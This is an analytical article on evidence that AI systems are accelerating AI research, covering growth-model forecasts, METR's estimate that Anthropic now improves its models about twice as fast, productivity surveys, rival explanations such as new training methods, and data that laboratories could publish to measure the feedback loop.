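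Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will occur within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten years of progress will. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so it would take six years of software progress alone to produce three years of overall progress.

The one-year results depend little on feedback. If software progress sped up only once, by a factor drawn from the same distribution, and then stayed at that speed, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least 6. Fitting in ten years would require at least 20.

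| Outcome | With feedback | One-off speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, and feedback affects only the chance of a short, intense burst. The headline figures are therefore mostly a forecast of the initial speed-up, for which there is little evidence. Five researchers guessed that such systems would speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. Other methods in the paper give software speed-ups of 5 to 417 times, for AI systems of different abilities.

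Forethought acknowledges that guesswork strongly affects its results and advises readers not to trust more than one significant figure. Its estimate of the distance to software's limits is especially uncertain because it is the product of rough guesses about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. Ho and Whitfill raise a more basic objection, that economists built this kind of growth model for inputs that rise by a few per cent a year. The model puts no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it allows nearly infinite progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

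### The index in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

Globaia reports that GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023 and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of 137 would have reached only 167 by then, but one model is too little evidence of a new trend.

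Stronger evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own version of the index, on which scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate of the ratio between the two rates as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be a surprise.

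The interval doesn't account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, but it could be too low if the other companies' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks.

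If software normally supplies half of progress and the other half kept its usual pace, software progress would have had to triple for total progress to double before full automation. That is more than the lowest speed-up Davidson and Houlden assume for fully automated research, which is 2.

### Code, tasks and productivity

Laboratories publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company is handing AI development over to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

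Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than a factor of eight, because coding is only part of the work. METR (2026) estimates the gain with a formula that divides work into coding and everything else. If the share of time spent coding, β, stays the same, a worker's output rises by a factor of 8^β. Someone who codes for half the day becomes 2.8 times as productive, and someone who codes for a quarter of it becomes 1.7 times as productive. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful when code takes so little effort to write.

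Anthropic also divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude does. According to Globaia's account of the results, Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Claude had not fully automated any of the work. Most of the ratings came from Claude, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for two staff members rating the same task.

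Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, this doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent per point only if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart, which is under two months of progress at 29 points a year. If the models were three months apart, the gain would be about 10 per cent per point.

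There are good reasons not to take survey estimates of productivity gains literally. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the gain in speed at 3 times. Speed gains can exceed value gains because some of the tasks people speed up weren't worth doing at the slower pace. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

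Controlled trials have become harder to run. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment that compared developers' work with and without AI. METR (2026) reported that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the trial would understate the speed-up.

### Why a steeper curve doesn't reveal its cause

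Under Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, Anthropic's index gains 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold rise in compute or algorithmic efficiency. For the index to go from gaining 15 points a year to 29, the product of the two must go from growing about tenfold a year to about 87-fold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, annual growth in algorithmic efficiency must have risen from about 2-fold to 19-fold. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing about 2-fold a year, compute must have grown 39-fold.

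METR had the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The remaining possible causes include better data, more staff, more experiments, a new training method and AI labour. If a laboratory that used to double its staff and experimental compute every year begins to triple them, its research effort grows nearly 60 per cent faster. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic progress eventually speeds up by the same proportion, without any help from AI.

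METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

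The public scores also fit a rival explanation, a change in training method. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a November 2026 post (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's index slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training of reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's slope didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Both companies sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same training method, introduced a year later. This would explain the doubling of the slope, but not why METR, after seeing the internal data, gave most of the credit to AI.

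The shape of the curve is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A larger model can raise the curve once without making later research faster.

Forecasts for 2027 depend on which explanation is right. If the acceleration was a one-off and the new pace holds, the year will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth, Globaia reports.

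According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses its safety threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had done so by July. The threshold doesn't test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. Even proof that AI caused the whole doubling wouldn't settle that, because ideas could be getting harder to find faster than AI speeds up research.

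Davidson separates the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence that at least one link is stronger than he had thought. People who doubt that AI labour was responsible should therefore raise their estimate of what ordinary research effort achieves. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but far from inevitable.

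### Measuring the feedback

Laboratories already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish figures that would narrow down each part of the condition:

| Unknown | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and inference, with an index of their prices |
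| Effect of capability on effort | Trials that give researchers models of different strengths |
| Substitution between labour and compute | Trials that vary how much of each a team gets |
| Whether better algorithms help equally at all sizes | Efficiency measured at several scales of training |

The spending figures need a price index because dollar totals also change with prices. No standard index fits AI research, since computing prices fall rapidly while wages don't.

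A trial comparing two AI models would get around developers' refusal to work without AI, because every participant would have a model. The number of researchers needed depends heavily on the gap between the models. Suppose researchers' productivity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and the trial must distinguish a 15 per cent effect per ECI point from a 9 per cent one, with a standard error half the size of the difference. It would need about 440 researchers in each group if the models were one point apart, but only about 18 if they were five points apart. The wider gap would give an average effect over five points, so the trial could miss a recent rise in the effect.

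To measure substitution, a laboratory could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. Doubling labour alone would reveal a severe bottleneck, but little else. If labour and compute start out equally important, doubling labour would raise output by 41 per cent when σ is 1 and by 47 per cent when σ is 2.58. With ten times the labour, output would rise 3.2-fold and 4.6-fold respectively, a difference that is much easier to detect. Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment is impractical, but a team could run ten times as many AI agents. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

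METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun showed steep diminishing returns to AI labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements. If this holds for research in general, running more copies of the same agents will add little, and further acceleration will depend on better agents.

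Ho and Whitfill propose retraining models with old and new data and algorithms to find out how much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A decisive test of this would need enough computing power for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could carry it out.
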